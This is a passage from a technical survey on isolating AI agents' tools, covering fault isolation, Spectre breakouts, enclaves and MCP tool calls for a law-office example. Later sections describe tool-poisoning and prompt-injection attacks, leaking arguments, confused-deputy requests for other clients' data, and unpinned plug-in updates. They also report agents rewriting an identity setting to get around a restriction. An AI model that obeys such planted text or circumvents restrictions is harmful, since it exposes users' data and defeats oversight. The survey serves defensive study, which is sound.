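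Segue reduces this overhead on x86 processors. It keeps the starting address of the linear memory in a segment register, a leftover from an older memory system, so many memory accesses take one instruction instead of two. On an Intel i9-13900KS fixed at 2.2 GHz, Segue removed 44.7% of Wasm's overhead on a set of standard benchmarks. In Firefox, which uses Wasm to sandbox a font library, a test page took 264 milliseconds to render without a sandbox, 356 with one and 287 with Segue added. Segue also cut the slowdown of an x86 version of LFI from 17.4% to 9.4%.

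Programs on most x86 processors can use 2^47 addresses. If each module takes up 2^33 of them, a process has room for at most 16,384 modules. ColorGuard fits in more by placing other modules' memory in the guard regions and giving neighbors different hardware tags, called colors. The processor lets the running module access only memory of its own color. In a test with Wasmtime, this raised the number of memories from 14,582 to 218,716 and added about 20 nanoseconds each time execution entered or left a module. The law office would not need this, but a company that runs tools for thousands of customers might.

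Even a simple memory layout depends on the engine calculating every boundary correctly. ColorGuard changed Wasmtime's memory allocator, where most of the engine's reported security flaws have occurred. Review and automated testing had found nothing wrong, but when Narayan and colleagues attempted a formal proof, they found an arithmetic bug and four missing safety conditions.

Wasm also does little to protect a module from its own bugs. *Walma* (2026) points out that the linear memory holds all of a module's data with no internal barriers, so an overflow in one part can corrupt another. If the contract tool is honest but has such a bug, the other party to a deal could send a contract file designed to trigger it and change the renewal date in the table, without anything leaving the sandbox.

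### Reads and confinement

The original technique has low overhead because it guards only writes and jumps. A contract tool fenced this way could not change the email token, but it could read the token from the host's memory and hide it in the table it returns. This form of SFI therefore protects the integrity of the host's data but not its secrecy, and does not by itself confine the guest.

*Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017) defines the full policy more strictly, requiring every read and write to stay within the data region and every jump to go to the code region or an approved address outside it. Implementations often leave reads unguarded because programs read memory more often than they write to it. When Wahbe and colleagues guarded reads as well, the average slowdown rose from 4.3% to 21.8% on the DECstation and 17.6% on the Alpha.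 The gap is smaller on recent processors. LFI slows programs by about 1% without read guards and 6% to 7% with them, and the extra slowdown seems acceptable when the host's memory holds an email token.

Native Client on ARM and 64-bit x86 left reads unguarded for a different reason. The browser kept its cookies and other secrets in another process, so the plug-in's process contained little worth stealing. The law office could do the same by running the contract tool in a process that never receives the email token.

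Checking the tool's reads limits what it can learn, but the tool still needs the contract to do its job. It could pass the contract's text on through any system call the arbitration code allows, or through the covert channels Lampson described. Full SFI therefore provides only part of confinement, and the host has to control the tool's outputs separately.

### Leaks through speculative execution

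Read guards are also vulnerable to Spectre attacks. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the instructions that would follow. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. A malicious program can time its own reads to find out what is in the cache, and use this to obtain data it should not be able to read.

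Cauligi, Guarnieri and colleagues (2022), in *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing*, describe two kinds of attack on SFI. In a breakout, the guest reads memory outside its own sandbox:

1. The guest's compiled code contains two blocks that run under opposite conditions, so normally only one of them runs.
2. One block temporarily stores another value in the register that holds the sandbox's starting address. The other reads memory relative to that register.
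3. The processor guesses wrongly and runs both. If the guest controls the stored value, it can read any address in the process, including that of the email token.
4. The guest uses the result to choose which of its own memory locations to load next. It then tests which location has become faster to read, and so recovers the secret.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker causes another program to leak its own data. Suppose the host checks that an entry number is below 64 before reading that entry from a list. If the contract tool supplies a larger number and the processor wrongly predicts that the number will pass the check, the host briefly reads past the end of the list. The next memory access can leave a trace of what the host read.

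*Swivel* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2021) is a Wasm compiler that defends against both kinds of attack. It reserves a register for the sandbox's starting address and cuts every memory position down to the size of the sandbox before use. It also divides the code into blocks and ensures that even a wrongly guessed jump lands at the start of one. One version clears the processor's record of past jumps when execution enters the sandbox. Another uses newer Intel hardware to detect a wrong guess and then clears the address registers, so any further reads go to invalid addresses.

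The versions designed to eliminate the attacks slowed benchmark programs by between 3.3% and 240.2%. A version that uses randomness to make the attacks harder slowed them by at most 10.3%. Even the high figures are 9 to 36 times smaller than the overhead of earlier defenses, which make the processor wait at risky points. Cauligi and colleagues later formally analyzed the guarantees and found that the version for newer Intel hardware prevents leaks through the data cache but not through the order in which instructions run, which an attacker may also be able to detect by timing.

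Segment matching compares two values and then branches, and a processor can guess the branch wrongly. Address sandboxing avoids this risk by calculating a safe address without branching. LFI's guards also calculate addresses, and LFI permits jumps to any instruction inside the sandbox. Yedidia concludes that this design prevents breakouts but not poisoning. The proposed remedy for poisoning is an ARM feature that keeps the branch predictions of different sandboxes apart. Linux did not yet support it in 2024, and Yedidia could not measure its effect on performance. Hardware-assisted Fault Isolation, an extension proposed by Sahita, Tullsen, Stefan and others, would build sandboxing into the processor and is also meant to resist Spectre.

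Moving the email token to another process would protect it from the breakout described above, because the tool's process would no longer contain it. But some side channels also work between processes, so the token is safer still on a machine that does not run the tool.

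## Enclaves and mutual distrust: who is protected from whom

Confinement and SFI protect the law office from the contract tool. The tool's author may also have something to protect, such as rules for recognizing renewal clauses, which took years to develop. If the tool runs on the office's desktop, neither technique prevents the office from copying the rules.

Confinement and SFI can be used when only the host distrusts the guest, although it is commonly claimed that the distrust must be mutual. Both suit, for example, a free, open-source tool whose author has no secrets to keep from the office using it.

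### Three trust models

*SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviews 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems that divide a program into parts with limited privileges. It finds that every arrangement combines three basic trust models. A sandbox limits one untrusted part to protect everything else. For example, a web server might sandbox the code that reads incoming requests, in case it contains a bug an attacker can exploit. A safebox limits everything else to protect one trusted part, such as the code that holds an encryption key. Under mutual distrust, two parts have no privileges over each other.

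Protection can also cover different properties. Integrity means that a part cannot write outside its own area, confidentiality means that it cannot read outside that area, and availability means that it cannot stop other parts from running. Two programs may therefore be protected from each other's writes but not from each other's reads.

Lefeuvre and colleagues only studied divisions within a single program, but their three models also describe the relation between a host and an enclave.

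### Do confinement and SFI require symmetric distrust?

Lampson noted that the service needs protection from the customer because it may be a proprietary program or have private data. But confinement is a sandbox, and its rules do not depend on the service needing protection. The law office can deny the contract tool any memory between calls, and calculate its fee in advance, even if the tool's code is public.

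SFI between a host and a guest is also a sandbox, so it protects only the host. The guards are all in the guest's code, and the host can read and change anything in the guest's memory, including the contract tool's rules.

Protection between two guests, by contrast, is mutual. If the host loads both the contract tool and the currency converter with SFI, neither can change the other's data or run its code except through approved calls. In the original version of SFI, this mutual distrust covers only integrity, because unguarded reads let each guest see the other's memory. Wahbe and colleagues describe their goal as lower-overhead isolation for "cooperating but distrustful software modules", which readers could easily take to mean that all SFI is symmetric.

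Adding guards to the host's code would not make SFI symmetric in practice, because the office controls the program that loads and verifies the code and could leave those guards out. To protect the tool from the office, the tool's author needs an enforcer that the office does not control.

Schroeder's 1972 thesis, *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, addresses how to protect each of two cooperating subsystems from the other. In its main example, a consulting firm sells the use of its expensive model of a large city's traffic on a shared computer. A planning board wants to run the model on possible expressway routes, which it needs to keep secret for now. The board must not be able to read the firm's programs or survey data, and the firm must not be able to read the board's files. The firm also needs usage records that the board cannot alter, so that it can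 bill the board.

Multics, the system Schroeder worked on, could not protect two programs from each other within one process. Its levels of privilege were nested, so a more privileged program could access everything a less privileged one could. Schroeder designed a processor that gives each program an independent set of permissions, called a domain. When the board's program calls the firm's model, the processor switches domains and lets the model use the call's arguments until the call returns. The shared computer's hardware and supervisor software enforce the boundary, and both parties have to trust them.

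The design does not stop the firm's model from storing the routes it receives and revealing them later. In a footnote, Schroeder doubted that technical means alone could solve this problem and suggested program certification and legal redress instead. Lampson took up this problem in his 1973 note but set aside the protection of the service, which Schroeder had addressed.

| Arrangement | Protects | Against | Trust model | Still exposed |
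|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder's subsystems (1972) | Both programs | Each other | Mutual distrust | Data passed as arguments |
| Lampson's confinement (1973) | The customer | The service | Sandbox | The service's code and data |
| SFI, host and guest (1993) | The host | The guest | Sandbox | The guest's memory, and the host's secrets if reads are unguarded |
| SFI, two guests (1993) | Both guests | Each other | Mutual distrust, for integrity | Each guest's secrets if reads are unguarded |

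Confinement and software fault isolation therefore protect only the host. They work when the guest needs no protection, which is the usual situation with a stranger's tool. They can also be part of a design that protects both, but something else has to protect the guest from the host.

### How an enclave works

An enclave is a region of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu et al., 2016) describes how this works in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The enclave is part of an ordinary program's address space, but software outside the enclave cannot read or change its contents. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip for main memory, and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) that reveals any tampering.

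Suppose the law office's computer supports SGX, and the author wants to run the contract tool there without revealing the clause rules:

1. The host creates an enclave and loads the tool's code into it, without the rules. The processor computes a hash of the enclave's initial contents.
2. The hardware issues an attestation, which is signed evidence of exactly which code was loaded. The author's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the genuine tool.
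3. The server sends the rules over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The attestation can include the values used to agree on the encryption key, so the office cannot substitute a channel of its own.
4. To process a contract, the host enters the enclave at one of its fixed entry points. It cannot jump to an arbitrary instruction, for example to skip a license check.
5. The tool reads the contract from the host's ordinary memory and writes the finished table there.
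6. If the tool needs a file, it has to leave the enclave and ask the operating system. It must check the answer, since a hostile system could return misleading values.

The tool can save the rules for later by encrypting them with a key that the processor gives only to the same code on the same machine. The operating system still controls when the enclave runs and can stop it at any time, so an enclave provides integrity and confidentiality but not availability.

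An enclave reverses the protection a sandbox provides by hiding the guest from the host. SFI restricts what the guest can do to the host and lets the host inspect the guest.

Hunt and colleagues found that entering and leaving an enclave took 3.9 microseconds on a laptop with a 2.3 GHz Intel processor. Creating even a small one took 30 milliseconds. These delays would hardly matter to the law office, because the language model takes far longer to produce each request.

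The protection is incomplete because the operating system manages the enclave's memory pages and can observe which ones the code uses. Hunt and colleagues cite attacks that used this information to reconstruct words in documents and parts of images. Programs on the same processor core can also learn about an enclave by timing cache accesses. If the contract tool consults a different page of rules for each type of clause, the office might learn something about the rules without reading them.

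### Malicious enclaves

SGX does little to protect a program from an enclave inside it. Code in an enclave cannot run privileged instructions, but it can access any part of the program's address space that does not belong to another enclave. If the agent host keeps the email token in its own memory and loads the contract tool as an enclave in the same process, the tool can read the token. The host has less protection than with the original SFI, which at least prevented the guest from writing to the host's memory.

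The enclave also makes an attack harder to detect. The office can examine the tool's code before loading it, but it cannot examine what the author's server later sends through the encrypted channel. Attestation does not help, because it identifies the code without showing whether the code is harmless.

As with SFI, the office could run the tool in a separate process that never receives the token, and limit that process's system calls. The processor would still hide the tool's memory from the office. The tool could still leak the contract it reads.

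The same problem arises when the law office sends a contract to an enclave on someone else's server. The server's operator cannot read the enclave's memory, but the tool could copy the contract into ordinary memory, which the operator can read. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, argue that this is a general weakness of enclaves. The hardware protects private memory but does not limit what the enclave's code writes to shared memory, so the user has to trust all the code that can access the private memory.

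### MiniBox: a sandbox in both directions

*MiniBox* (Li, McCune and colleagues, 2014) presented a "two-way sandbox" for cloud platforms that run their customers' applications. It is designed to protect the platform from a malicious application and the application from a malicious or compromised operating system.

MiniBox rejects the obvious design of putting an existing sandbox, such as Google's Native Client, into protected memory with the application, for three reasons. The sandbox is complex, so an application that found a bug in it might then attack the operating system. The operating system could also attack the application through its replies to system calls. Finally, isolating the application from the operating system makes it difficult to support the application while it runs.

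MiniBox instead puts a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, between the two sides to prevent each from accessing the other's memory. It divides the functions of Native Client between the two sides. Code on the application's side handles system calls whose replies could be used in an attack, such as requests for more memory. The remaining calls go through the hypervisor, which copies their arguments into a buffer of limited size. Because the application cannot choose the buffer's location, it cannot use a call to overwrite the operating system's data. Code on the operating system's side then checks the arguments before passing them on.

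If the law office ran the contract tool in MiniBox, the tool's author could keep the rules secret from the office's operating system, and the tool could open only the files that the office's checks allow. Both sides would have to trust the hypervisor and write their own code carefully. The application's protection depends on it having no memory bugs, and the operating system's protection depends on the permitted system calls having no vulnerabilities. MiniBox does not prevent side-channel attacks or denial of service.

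### Ryoan: SFI inside an enclave

Ryoan is designed for a harder case, in which the tool's author may also operate the server. The user wants to send secret data to the tool, but the tool and the server's operating system may work together to steal it. An enclave alone would not prevent this, because the tool could be written to send the data out.

Ryoan runs the tool inside a Native Client sandbox and runs that sandbox inside an SGX enclave. The enclave protects the sandbox from the server, and the sandbox's SFI guards prevent the tool from writing to memory outside the enclave. Before sending any data, the user checks an attestation that the genuine sandbox is running. The user does not have to trust the tool's author or the server's operator, but everyone has to trust Ryoan and the processor.

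If the contract tool ran on its author's server under Ryoan, each contract would go through the following steps:

1. The tool starts up and loads its clause rules. At this stage it may still use files and the network, because it has not received any of the office's data.
2. Ryoan receives the whole contract over an encrypted connection and only then gives it to the tool.
3. The tool can no longer make system calls to the operating system. It works with temporary files that Ryoan keeps in the enclave's memory.
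4. Ryoan pads or cuts the output to a size that depends only on the size of the input, then encrypts it and sends it to the office.
5. Ryoan erases everything the tool has changed since it received the contract.

The last step enforces Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no information between calls. Restarting the tool for each input would also work, but it could be very slow. A virus scanner in Hunt and colleagues' tests took about 25 seconds to load its database and only about an eighth of a second to process an email. Ryoan instead saves a copy of the program's memory after startup and restores the parts that have changed, which takes less than 10 milliseconds.

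The tool can still leak data through the time it takes to finish. Ryoan can limit this leak to a few bits per contract by allowing only a few finishing times, but the prototype could not enforce a single fixed time. Ryoan also relies on future hardware to stop leaks through memory pages and the processor cache.

A service can combine tools from several companies. In one of Hunt and colleagues' examples, a health company prepares a customer's genetic data and sends it to another company's machine-learning tool. Ryoan labels the data with the names of the customer and the health company. Each company's tool can remove only its own label, so the machine-learning company cannot release the customer's or the health company's data.

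Hunt and colleagues compared four applications under Ryoan with the same applications on ordinary Linux. The hardware they needed was not yet available, so they simulated part of SGX's overhead by adding delays.

| Application | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 27% |
| Email filtering | 48% |
| Translation | 91% |
| Health analysis | 419% |

The health analysis needed about a millisecond of computing per request, so most of its time went to the fixed work of padding the data and resetting the tool. Image recognition took about two seconds per request. A contract tool that spends a few seconds on each document would probably be closer to the image result.

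### MICA: controlling the connections between enclaves

Al Sadi and colleagues argue that sandboxes such as Ryoan's are a poor fit for agents, which need a rich software environment and often generate code as they run, which Ryoan does not let confined tools do. Their system, MICA, leaves the code inside each enclave alone and controls the connections between enclaves. They call this a modern take on Lampson's confinement problem.

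MICA uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which each enclave is a whole virtual machine, called a realm. Suppose the law office moves its agent to a rented server and puts the agent host, the contract tool and a network gateway in separate realms. Each realm submits a policy that lists which memory it shares with which realms. MICA's firmware then blocks every unlisted connection, and the realm cannot change its policy later.

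A policy can also restrict what the other realms connect to. The agent host's policy could require that the contract tool has no direct access to the server's operating system and shares memory with no other realm. The tool then could not pass a contract to the currency converter, even if the converter was allowed to use the network. This restriction resembles Lampson's transitivity rule. An attestation covers the whole group, so the office can check every policy before it sends a contract.

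The arrangement also protects the tool's author, because neither the office nor the company that owns the server can read the tool's realm. All three have to trust the processor and its firmware. The office also has to trust the gateway, which controls what leaves the group. MICA can block or clean up signals that a realm sends to the server's operating system, but it does not eliminate timing channels.

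Processors that support the Confidential Compute Architecture are not yet widely available, so Al Sadi and colleagues approximated their performance on an ordinary Arm development board:

- MICA added 3,723 lines, or 7%, to the trusted firmware.
- Starting a realm took 2% to 4% longer, and submitting a policy took about 1.5 seconds.
- Attestation took 246 milliseconds for a group of two realms and 598 for three.
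- Setting up shared memory took about 0.06 seconds per page, or nearly four seconds for a 64-page connection.
- Once connected, realms exchanged messages 2.5 to 14.5 times faster than by sending encrypted data through ordinary memory.

Most of this overhead occurs once, when the group starts. It would be minor for an agent that runs all day, but noticeable if the office created a new realm for each contract.

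Containers are a more common way to run agents' tools, and they usually offer no protection from the host. *NACRE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so anyone who controls the kernel can read a tool's memory and credentials. It proposes an extension to RISC-V processors that lets the kernel schedule a container and assign it memory without being able to read the container's contents. In an emulator, basic system operations stayed within 3.5% of their speed in an ordinary container, and a web server handled 1.9% less traffic. The prototype does not yet include attestation, so a tool's author could not check remotely that the protection is active.

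### User, host, model and tool

SFI and SGX each draw one boundary between two sides. An agent involves at least four parties, and their distrust is rarely symmetric. In an example from Al Sadi and colleagues, the user trusts the agent's supplier but not the model's supplier. The two suppliers do not trust each other, and nobody trusts the server's owner.

The table applies this approach to the law office.

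| Party | Holds | Needs protection from |
|---|---|---|
| User (the law office) | The contracts, the email account and the authority to approve actions | The tool, which could leak or misreport a contract; the model, which could follow instructions hidden in one; the operator of any remote service that receives a contract |
| Agent host | The email token, the policy and the record of tool calls | The tool, which could read or change the host's memory; the model, which could request harmful calls |
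| Model | Its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), which belong to its provider, and the text of the current task | The user and the host, if the model runs on a machine where they could copy the weights; the tool, whose output could contain hidden instructions |
| Tool | Its code and rules, its own access keys and perhaps other customers' data | The user and the host, who could copy the code or keys; the model, whose requests could reach another customer's data |

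The model is a third party that neither the host nor the tool can fully trust. When the model requests a call, the host cannot assume the lawyer wanted it, because a prompt injection in a contract may have caused the request. For the same reason, the tool cannot assume the lawyer approved a request from the lawyer's host.

Putting the model in an enclave would protect its weights and the text it processes, and attestation could show which model is running. Neither would show how the model will respond to a contract that contains hidden instructions. One of MICA's test setups places a separate checking program between the agent and the model, and the firmware prevents prompts and answers from bypassing it. The checking program still has to recognize harmful requests itself, because memory protection cannot detect them.

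### When does a tool need protection from its host?

Many local tools don't need protection from the host. If the contract tool is open source, uses no access keys of its own and handles only the office's documents, the office has nothing to steal from it, so an ordinary sandbox is enough.

The situation changes if the tool contains valuable code or data, such as the clause rules, or needs its own credentials. Suppose the contract tool reads scanned pages through a text-recognition service that the author pays for. If the author puts the access key in a program that runs on the office's desktop, the office can extract the key and use the service at the author's expense.

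A tool that serves many customers also has to protect them from one another. If it stores contracts for 50 law offices, a request from one office must not return another's documents. The tool has authority over all the documents, so it could become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. An enclave would not prevent this, so the tool has to check which customer each request comes from and what that customer may see.

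Authors can usually meet these needs without special hardware by running the tool on their own server. The rules and the access key stay there, and the office receives only the finished tables. The office could still learn something about the rules by submitting many test contracts, but the author can limit the number of requests or close the account.

Remote execution protects the author but prevents the office from confining the tool. The office must then rely on certification and legal redress, the remedies Schroeder suggested in 1972. A system like Ryoan could restore some technical protection, but only if the author agrees to run the tool inside it. For contracts that must not leave the building, the office needs a local tool. The author must then either let the office see the rules or ship the tool in an enclave, which the office would have to confine.

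## How an agent's tool call differs from a call into an enclave

Suppose the contract tool's developer sells it in two forms that share the same extraction code. One is an SGX enclave, which the law office's document software calls directly. The other is an MCP server on the office's computer, which the agent host calls when the model outputs a tool call. The table shows the steps in each call, from loading to the start of the extraction code.

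| Stage | Call into the enclave | Agent's tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the interface | The author lists the functions the host may call and the size of each input. | The author writes a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. |
| Loading | The processor measures the code and compares it with the author's signature. | The host starts the server, requests its list of tools and puts the descriptions into the model's input. |
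| Choosing the call | A programmer wrote the call into the document software before the office bought it. | The model picks a tool after reading the lawyer's question. |
| Filling in the arguments | The software passes the address and length of the open contract. | The model writes the arguments. |
| Crossing the boundary | Generated code checks the address and copies the contract into the enclave. | The host sends the arguments as a JSON message. |
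| Starting | The function runs on the copy. | The server unpacks the message and runs the function. |

SGX developers define the interface between the host application and the enclave in a separate file. An Intel program turns this file into matching code for both sides, so that calling the enclave looks like calling any other function. In an example from *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020), the file declares an input of 10 bytes. The generated code reserves 10 bytes inside the enclave and copies that much data from the host.

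The document software makes the same call every time a lawyer presses the same button, and a reviewer can read the code for that call beforehand. In an agent, the model generates the call at run time from text that includes the lawyer's question, the contract and whatever the installed tools' developers wrote about them, so the host's code contains no line that a reviewer could check for that call.

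### Safeguards that carry over

A narrow interface helps in both cases. The host can call only the enclave functions that the developer declared public. Intel's *Video Series* shows how the developer can further limit which of these the host can call while the enclave waits for it to carry out a request. The contract tool could similarly offer one function that takes a contract and returns a table, and no general function for running commands.

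Copying the arguments also works for a tool call, and it is easier there than for an enclave. An enclave shares an address space with its host, so it may read or write across its own boundary if it uses an unchecked address from the host, as Intel warns. The generated code prevents many such errors, but not all. *Guardian* (2021) notes that this code copies only the top level of a data structure, and that a developer can switch off the checks for any argument. According to *TeeRex* (2020), many cases still need handwritten checks, which are error-prone. The contract tool avoids this problem because a local MCP server runs in its own process and receives a message instead of a memory address.

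The host can check the identity of a tool's code before running it if the office stores the tool locally. For the contract tool, the host can hash the files, compare the result with the hash of the version the office reviewed, and refuse to start the tool if the two differ.

### Choosing the tool

A misleading manual from the enclave's author can't change which function the document software calls once that software is compiled, whereas a tool's description affects the model's choice every time. Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Les Dissonances* that agents select tools by their names and descriptions alone, whatever their code does. In one test, an agent needed a company's stock symbol to search for financial news. The model already knew the symbols of public companies, but it still called a tool described as looking them up.

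A tool's developer can put instructions to the model in the tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. The model reads the descriptions of all available tools before it picks one, so a poisoned tool can influence a task even if the model never calls it. For example, the developer of a currency converter could write in its description that office policy requires sending a copy of every contract to an outside address. The model might then send the copies with the host's own email tool.

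Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often such attacks work. They gave an agent five ordinary tools for handling files and web requests, a folder containing a planted secret, and a second server with poisoned tools. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models, and repeated the tests with 11 agent frameworks (libraries for building agent hosts) and once without a framework.

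The attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 runs that gave a usable result. The researchers' test server received the secret in 255 of these and a request without the secret in another 487. In the remaining 1,371, the model made a harmful call but no data reached the server. The attacks could still have done harm in practice, because in about half of all successful runs the model sent its request to a dummy tool, which recorded the call without passing anything on.

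The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of its runs and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Eight of the frameworks, and the setup without one, had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, although individual models varied more from one framework to another. None of the 11 frameworks checked descriptions before passing them to the model. Two had lower rates as a side effect of other design choices:

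- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that reused a legitimate tool's name.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still requested it.

Newer or more capable models do not always resist attacks better. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) notes that an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Anthropic's newer models resisted better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2. The lowest failure rates may understate the risk from new attacks, because the 45 attacks tested used published techniques that may have been in the models' training data. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

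Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner for suspicious descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of which only referred to another tool by name. Many of the attacks it missed used another language or phrased the instruction as a policy, and some were not in the description.

The researchers sent five reports to the four organizations responsible for this software, but none succeeded. The maintainers of the MCP development kit wanted the host to review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, said of its own library, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expected users to connect only to servers they trust, but a law office that finds its tools in a public registry has little basis for that trust.

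### Filling in the arguments

The enclave's interface limits how much data crosses the boundary, and the document software determines which data. When the lawyer presses the button, the software passes only the open contract.

A model can put anything from its input into a text field. Suppose the contract tool's schema has an optional field for "background that may help interpret the contract". The model has just read an email in which the client names its lowest acceptable price, and it includes that price as background. The request fits the schema, and the lawyer may never see the request.

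*Les Dissonances* shows how a tool's author can cause such leaks on purpose. The researchers wrote a tool described as a format checker for locations. Its argument had the harmless name "location", but the argument's separate description also asked for the user's current physical address. Agents that knew the address supplied it. A tool can also fetch its descriptions from the author's server when it starts, so someone who reviews the installed package sees only a harmless version.

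To find out how many existing tools were open to such interference, Li and colleagues built a program called Chord and tested 66 real tools from two frameworks. For each one, Chord worked as follows:

1. It wrote a malicious tool that claimed to prepare the real tool's input or check its output.
2. It gave an agent five tasks that needed the real tool and recorded whether the agent also called the malicious one. If this happened in fewer than three tasks, Chord rewrote the description and tried again, up to three times.
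3. If the agent did call the malicious tool, Chord tested whether that tool could collect the real tool's data or corrupt its results.

Chord inserted its malicious tool into the work of at least 75% of the 66 tools. It could collect data from 72% of these and corrupt the results of 68%, or a little over half of all the tools tested in each case. These rates apply to an attacker who tailors a tool to each target and can revise it. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4o, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

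Even a short, strictly checked argument can be dangerous if it selects whose data the tool uses. Suppose the lawyer has 50 clients, and the contract tool takes a client number. A contract from client 12 contains hidden text that causes the model to request client 31's documents. The tool checks that the lawyer may see those documents, then returns them. One successful injection can therefore reach the documents of all 50 clients, even though the task concerned only one.

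*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of argument in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of the trials, the researchers gave the model a plausible reason to request another customer's data. The model requested it in 26 of those, and the tool returned the data every time, even though its permission check worked correctly. This is a confused deputy problem, made harder because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel and may respond differently to the same input.

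The proposed remedy is to remove the argument. In the law office, the host would take the client number from the lawyer's open file and send it in a signed credential, so the model could not name another client. The agent must not have access to the credential, because in 12 of 56 trials, agents got around the restriction by rewriting the setting that stored the customer's identity.

### Changes after approval

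An enclave's signature covers its content and layout. Intel states that an enclave that does not match its signature fails to initialize. *EnclaveDom* (2019) explains that the developer must therefore finalize all the measured code in advance.

An agent's tools are much less fixed than the code in an enclave. Even a skill on the user's own computer may depend on text stored elsewhere. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR demonstrated this with a harmless skill, which contained no malicious code but directed agents to a web page. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, but AIR could still rewrite the page afterwards. The firm says the skill reached about 26,000 agents and collected only the user's email address from them.

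An enclave can also fetch data after the processor has measured its code, as the contract tool does with its clause rules, but the measured code determines what happens to that data. In a skill, the text of a linked page may itself direct the model, so changing the page can have the same effect as changing a program.

Pinning is the usual protection against later changes to a plug-in, a package that may contain skills and other tools. A marketplace reviews one version and records its hash, and agents are supposed to install only that version. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) had requested the pinned version without checking what they received. Anyone who controlled a plug-in's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would then install that code without any action by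 the user and report that it had the reviewed version.

Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the hash of the fetched code with the pinned hash and stops if they differ. An SGX processor likewise measures the code it has actually loaded. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. As of September 21, Microsoft had not released a fix, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

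Pinning one package may also leave what it calls unpinned. Red Hat (2026) describes a chain in which a skill runs a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to install the plug-in. To know what it has approved, the office would need to pin every link in the chain or block the links it cannot pin.

### Combining tools reviewed one at a time

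A program that uses several enclaves has code that determines their order and passes data between them, and a reviewer can examine that code along with each enclave. In an agent, data passes between skills and tools through the model's input, where the output of one is available for use with the next, and the model determines their order during the task.

Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, studied attacks that spread a harmful goal over several skills. One of their examples is a set of three skills for reviewing a patient's prescriptions:

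1. A skill that extracts the patient's history gives less prominence to recently discontinued drugs.
2. A skill that looks for interactions lowers the severity of any that involve those drugs.
3. A skill that writes the summary leaves out low-priority warnings.

Each change is medically defensible, but together they can remove a warning about a severe interaction before it reaches the doctor. A scanner that checks each skill separately will find nothing obvious to reject.

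The researchers used a team of AI agents to modify real skills and produced 213 test cases, averaging 3.25 skills each. Every modified skill had to pass a security review on its own, and undoing any one change had to prevent the harm. Across three agent systems and eight models, the attacks succeeded in 89.4% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% for Qwen 3 72B. Changing the agent system changed the rate by less than six percentage points for any model.

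The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked during its construction, so 89.4% is not the success rate of a typical attempt. The attacker must also control at least two skills on the same agent, but users often install a set of related skills from one publisher. The law office, for example, might install separate skills for extracting clauses, rating risks and writing summaries, all by the contract tool's author.

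Benign tools can also become dangerous in combination. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) treats a skill as a set of capabilities and considers every order in which an agent could use some or all of them, each at most once. Suppose a contract skill can read a file and write a table. Those two capabilities allow four sequences. An email skill that can search messages, look up a contact and send mail allows 15. An agent with both skills has five capabilities and 325 sequences (5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120). Reviewing the skills separately covers only 19 of these. The other 306 include reading a confidential file and then sending mail.

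*Runaway Reaction* states the consequence as a theorem. If a combination of two skills is safe, each skill is safe alone, but two skills that are safe alone may be unsafe together. The first part holds because every sequence available to one skill is also available to the pair.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) checked 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills against a list of forbidden combinations, such as access to private data together with network access. It found a match in 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. Most of these may never cause harm, because the count covers what the skills could do together, not what an agent did with them. But a host that refused every matching pair would block many ordinary uses, including a lawyer's request to email a finished table to the client.

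### What better engineering could remove

Changes to local code after approval are largely an engineering problem. The host can hash everything it installs, including descriptions and schemas, and ask for a new review when anything changes. It can also save a copy of any linked text during the review and give the model only that copy. For a remote tool, hashing the description would detect changes to the description but not to the code behind it. Detecting code changes would require attestation from the server, and therefore the operator's cooperation.

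Engineering can also reduce the tool author's influence over the model's choice. The office could write its own description of the contract tool or generate one from the code, as the system TRUSTDESC does, according to *Weighing the Envelope*. The host could also replace the free-text field with a reference to the open contract and fetch the text itself. These changes would close the routes that a stranger controls through the tool's interface, but an instruction hidden in a contract could still influence the model, because the model has to read contracts to do its work.

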